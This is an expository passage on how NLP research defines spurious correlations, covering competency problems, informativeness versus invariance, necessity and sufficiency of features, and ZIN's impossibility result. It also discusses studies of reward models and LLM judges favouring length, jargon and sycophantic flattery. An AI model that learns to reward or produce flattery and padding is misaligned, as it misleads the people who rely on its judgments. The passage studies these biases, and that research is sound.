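Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that if a task requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label by itself. They call such a task a competency problem. With three equally common labels, every word should occur with each label a third of the time. The invented word from the section on word counts breaks this rule because it occurs with the contradiction label 60 percent of the time, giving a z-statistic of 9.8. Gardner and colleagues would call that correlation spurious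 whether the word was "cat" or "not".

Gardner and colleagues argue that competent readers don't judge a review by the word "amazing", because they know that it can follow a negation or be sarcastic. The word predicts praise only because reviewers rarely use it in those ways. A model can learn this fact about how people write reviews without learning how words combine into meaning. Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who just wants an accurate classifier should use the correlation. Their rule is for data meant to test understanding, and it makes much more sense there than for a company's support tickets.

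Even there, Gardner and colleagues allow an exception. One of their data sets is about whether a phrase belongs to a verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". After "have", a phrase with "of" almost always belongs to the noun. They do not count this as an artifact, because English grammar nearly determines the answer. The z-statistic can't distinguish a rule of grammar from a habit of annotators, so someone who knows English has to do it.

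Data that meet the strict condition are also hard to produce. One approach is to have people edit existing examples and relabel them. Under strong simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that this removes the correlations if, for each word involved, an edit changes the label half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the median word came close to this, at 43 percent, and nearly all the correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the sentiment and the correlations stayed much the same, probably because an editor who turns praise into criticism replaces "excellent" with "awful", so each word keeps its usual label.

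### Words that predict and words that matter

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that the strict position treats very different correlations the same way. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. But replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A word is informative if its presence changes the probability of a label. The label is invariant to the word if changing only that word never changes the correct label.

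A word can help predict a label even when changing the word would not change the label. In Eisenstein's toy model, "pizza, positive" and "sushi, negative" each have a probability of (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have a probability of (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, 80 percent of pizza reviews are positive, although the name of the food has no effect on the sentiment. Correlations like this tend not to hold in data from other sources. Diners elsewhere might prefer sushi, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism.

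The reverse is also possible. Suppose these four reviews are equally common:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious. | positive |
| The pizza was disappointing. | negative |
| The pizza wasn't delicious. | negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing. | positive |

Every word occurs equally often with both labels, so the data pass the strict test. Yet changing "was" to "wasn't", or "delicious" to "disappointing", always reverses the sentiment, and a model that ignored either pair of words would do no better than chance.

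Real reviews are unevenly split between those with negation and those without. If 90 percent of both positive and negative reviews contain no negation, "delicious" will appear in a positive review 90 percent of the time, even if the writers aren't biased. Nearly every word in ordinary text will therefore be somewhat informative about the label. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that actors' names shouldn't affect the sentiment of a film review.

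### Necessary but not sufficient

Negation is harder to classify than "pizza", because it is both a habit of annotators and part of what a sentence means. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such features with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity is how often the right label changes when one replaces the feature, in texts that have both the feature and the label.
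- The probability of sufficiency is how often the label becomes right when one adds the feature, in texts that have neither.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so it is irrelevant. "Not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency. One of their examples has the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". This is a contradiction, but nobody could tell if the "not" were missing. A model should therefore rely on "not", and the fault is to rely on it without regard to the rest of the sentence. (Formally, they define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency. They admit that this makes practically every feature somewhat spurious, since context can change the effect of almost anything.)

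Whether a word should affect the answer determines how to test a model's use of it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make a small change that should reverse the label. Swapping one director's name for another is an invariance test. Treating the addition or removal of "not" as an invariance test would penalize a model for correctly changing its answer. Testing whether "not" alone is enough to produce an answer requires keeping the word and changing the rest of the text, as HANS does with word overlap.

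But changing the rest of the text can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested models on non-entailed pairs from HANS and on non-entailed pairs from MNLI in which more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words are also in the premise. BERT got 12.9 percent of the HANS pairs and 82.5 percent of the MNLI pairs right. RoBERTa-large got 56.2 and 93.6 percent. Many HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive or a sentence that begins with "probably", so some of the errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap. The MNLI figures may also overstate how well the models handle overlap, since many of the high-overlap pairs contain a negation that indicates the right answer.

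The distinction also matters for removing a feature from a model's activations. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data in which word overlap did not predict the label, and did the same with a planted "!!" at the end of some hypotheses. They then erased each feature with a series of probes. Erasing "!!" did little harm, but erasing overlap greatly lowered accuracy on the group of examples most affected. They attribute this to the model having combined overlap with other features to reach correct answers. But removing overlap took about 300 rounds, so some of the damage could come from the number of directions lost.

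Whether word overlap is necessary for entailment depends on which edits one allows. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Joshi and colleagues replace "doctor" in the hypothesis with "guard", which makes the pair neutral, and conclude that overlap is necessary for entailment. Ravuru and Srivastava call overlap logically independent of entailment, a view that fits replacing "doctor" with "physician" instead, which reduces the overlap but preserves the entailment.

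The table applies the three positions to three features. The entries for answer length are extrapolations, because all three papers are about classifying texts.

| Feature | Gardner and colleagues | Eisenstein | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" in an NLI hypothesis | spurious if it predicts a label | can be legitimate, since changing it can change the label | often necessary but not sufficient, so a fault only if the model neglects the context |
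| "Excellent" in a film review | spurious in a test of understanding, useful otherwise | legitimate, since changing it can reverse the sentiment | a strong reason that context can still overturn |
| Length of a chatbot's answer | spurious if it predicts which answer is better | spurious if the extra words add nothing | irrelevant if the extra words add nothing |

Length is hard to classify as a superficial cue or a legitimate reason because nobody can change it without changing something else about the answer. Added words may be padding, or they may supply a step that the explanation was missing. A preference for longer answers is a fault only to the extent that it rewards padding.

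### Why no sentiment word failed the test

A test can also implicitly depend on one of these positions. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, it selected ten features for each, mostly short lists of sentiment words. IMDB reviews with "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful" had 5.26 times the odds of being positive. Only five of the SST-2 features and eight of the IMDB ones occurred often enough for the editing test, and none of these counted as exploited by BERT. Removing them lowered the probability of the associated label by an average of 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

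Ravuru and Srivastava see this as confirmation that their test works, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. They also infer that the models have learned to ignore these words, but the result doesn't show that. The edits had to remove the listed words without adding synonyms, while preserving the sentiment. "An excellent film, and I was sorry when it ended" might become "I was sorry when this film ended". A model that uses "excellent" along with everything else in the review would call both versions positive. The test therefore detects reliance on a word only when the prediction changes despite the remaining evidence, so it misses ordinary use of the word. One could test for ordinary use by changing "excellent" to "awful" and checking whether the prediction changes, as it should.

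Another of their results suggests that BERT does use such information. Accuracy fell from 92.1 to 72.2 percent after they applied LEACE to the IMDB features. The drop isn't proof, because LEACE also removes information about the label when a feature correlates with it, and the sentiment experiments used one model and one training run.

Insults such as "idiot" in CivilComments are as much a part of toxicity as "excellent" is of praise. Removing them, often together with other cues, lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points, although the human check suggests that nearly all the edited comments were still toxic. BERT could apparently recognize praise without the listed words, but it often failed to recognize toxicity without the listed insults. If so, it was relying too heavily on a legitimate reason, and would miss hostile comments that are politely worded.

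### When the data fit two rules

One might hope that the training data would settle which feature is the real reason. They can't if the cue and the reason always occur together, as gender and profession did in the biographies used to test SHIFT. Suppose an NLI data set contains only the first two kinds of example in this table:

| Do the sentences conflict? | Is "never" in the hypothesis? | In the training data? | Prediction from "never" | Prediction from the conflict |
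|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | contradiction | contradiction |
| No | No | Yes | not a contradiction | not a contradiction |
| Yes | No | No | not a contradiction | contradiction |
| No | Yes | No | contradiction | not a contradiction |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly. We can tell that the second rule is right only because we know what "contradiction" means.

Real data usually include some examples of the last two kinds. These show which feature predicts the label better, but the better predictor need not be the legitimate one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, demonstrate this with data from two equally large sources and two features, A and B. Over all the data, A agrees with the label 75 percent of the time and B 85 percent. Two quite different processes could have produced these figures:

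| | Agreement in source 1 | Agreement in source 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A determines the label, with some noise | A 75%, B 80% | A 75%, B 90% | A 75%, B 85% |
| B determines the label, with some noise | A 80%, B 85% | A 70%, B 85% | A 75%, B 85% |

Under both processes, the two features agree with the label in 63.75 percent of examples, only A agrees in 11.25 percent, only B in 21.25 percent, and neither in 3.75 percent. If the sources are mixed, no analysis of the features and labels can tell the two processes apart. If each example is marked with its source, they are easy to tell apart, because the real reason is equally reliable in both sources.

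The researchers then built the two cases from images of handwritten digits, with shape as the legitimate reason in one and color in the other. In the test images, the superficial feature agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. A method that tries to infer the sources reached 67.2 percent accuracy when shape was the reason but only 17.8 percent when color was. A method that was given the sources reached 66.4 percent for shape and 84.7 percent for color.

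Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For data produced in this way, there is always another process that gives the same distribution but has different legitimate features. Methods that find spurious features from inputs and labels alone must therefore make a further assumption, for example that a model learns the superficial feature first. That may often be true, but the data can't confirm it.

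Texts often come with a source, and *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) points out that they fall naturally into categories such as news, encyclopedias, social media and film subtitles. However, an annotation habit can be just as stable across sources as a real reason. The hypothesis-only models did almost as well on new MNLI genres as on familiar ones, so comparing genres would probably not have identified "never" as a superficial cue.

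### Labelers as a source of information

A result for reward models seems to point the other way. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that one can recover the legitimate factors behind people's preferences even when nobody has said what the superficial ones are. They use differences between labelers. If one person scores answers by accuracy, clarity and length, and another by accuracy, clarity and politeness, the factors they share are accuracy and clarity. The proof assumes that:

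- every labeler takes all the legitimate factors into account;
- no superficial factor influences every labeler;
- each labeler's score is a weighted sum of factors, plus noise;
- the answers and the labelers' weights vary enough to separate the factors.

This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the labelers' different standards supply additional information, as the sources did for the digits. The result here depends mostly on the first two assumptions. Accuracy is no longer a shared factor if one labeler never checks facts, and length becomes a shared factor if everyone is impressed by it. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that length would then be indistinguishable from a legitimate reason. The proof guarantees a set of numbers that contains the same information as the shared factors, but the factors are not named, so someone would still have to interpret the numbers.

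Their experiments test only an easier case, in which the superficial feature is known. In one, they added "Yes, you are right." to answers so that the phrase usually went with the preferred answer in training. As they weakened this link in the test data, the accuracy of an ordinary reward model fell to 47 percent at worst, while theirs stayed at 63 percent or above. This version of their method counts a factor as legitimate only if it is statistically independent of the known feature. That rule is questionable for a feature like length, because thorough answers tend to be longer, so thoroughness would count as superficial too.

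### Human judgment as the yardstick

For chatbot answers, researchers usually decide whether a cue is superficial by asking people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o used the double rewriting introduced in *RATE* to produce 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference. The researchers then gave the same pairs to four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

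How strongly a reward model prefers a feature is a poor guide to whether the preference is a fault, because people may prefer that feature just as much. Reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and the two conflicted on only around 15 percent of pairs. Reward models chose the answer with more jargon only 47.5 percent of the time, but people chose it only 20.9 percent of the time, and the models went against the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Reward models chose the longer answer 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people. Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations.

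The yardstick itself is imprecise. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75 percent on this measure, or somewhat less if some of them could vote for a tie. The actual figures were 71.9 percent for length, 74.1 for sycophancy, 77.3 for jargon, 80.7 for structure and 85.7 for vagueness. For length and sycophancy, then, the majority vote on any one pair means little, and part of the conflict with the models is probably noise. People's average preference over about 90 pairs is more trustworthy. (For vagueness, the three judges were authors of the paper, because the questions required expertise.)

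People's preference for a cue can also depend on what else differs between the answers. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one answer contained it. Yet they mostly rejected jargon when little else differed. In the training data, jargon may often accompany real expertise. As in Eisenstein's distinction, jargon can predict the better answer even though adding it makes an answer worse.

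Misjudging which features are faults can make a model worse. The researchers trained the reward models against each of the five features separately, by adding the feature to answers that people had rejected. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. For structure, which people like, conflict rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. With so few pairs, the increase could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect from penalizing a preference that people share.

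### When people share the bias

A model's agreement with people shows that its preference is common, but not that it is legitimate. In the same study, people chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar or slightly lower rate. The language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Compared with people, only the judges choose the sycophantic answer too often. But if sycophancy shouldn't count in an answer's favor at all, the reward models are also flawed, and they may have learned this flaw from people.

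Asking more people tends to cancel out individual quirks, but not biases that come from the wider society or from instructions everyone has read. Gardner and colleagues make this point about annotators in general. The example of animals outdoors in the SNLI guidelines, for instance, would have influenced a large group of workers as easily as a small one. Replacing the people with a language model doesn't solve the problem either, since that model may share the reward model's biases.

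Some judgments can be checked against a standard that does not depend on anyone's preferences. An invented quotation is false even if every reader finds it convincing, and a patient's later test results can show whether a suggested diagnosis was right. Most judgments of quality have no such standard, so whoever is responsible for the task has to state what should count. For example, a preference for applicants who speak Spanish is hard to defend for a software job unless the job calls for Spanish.
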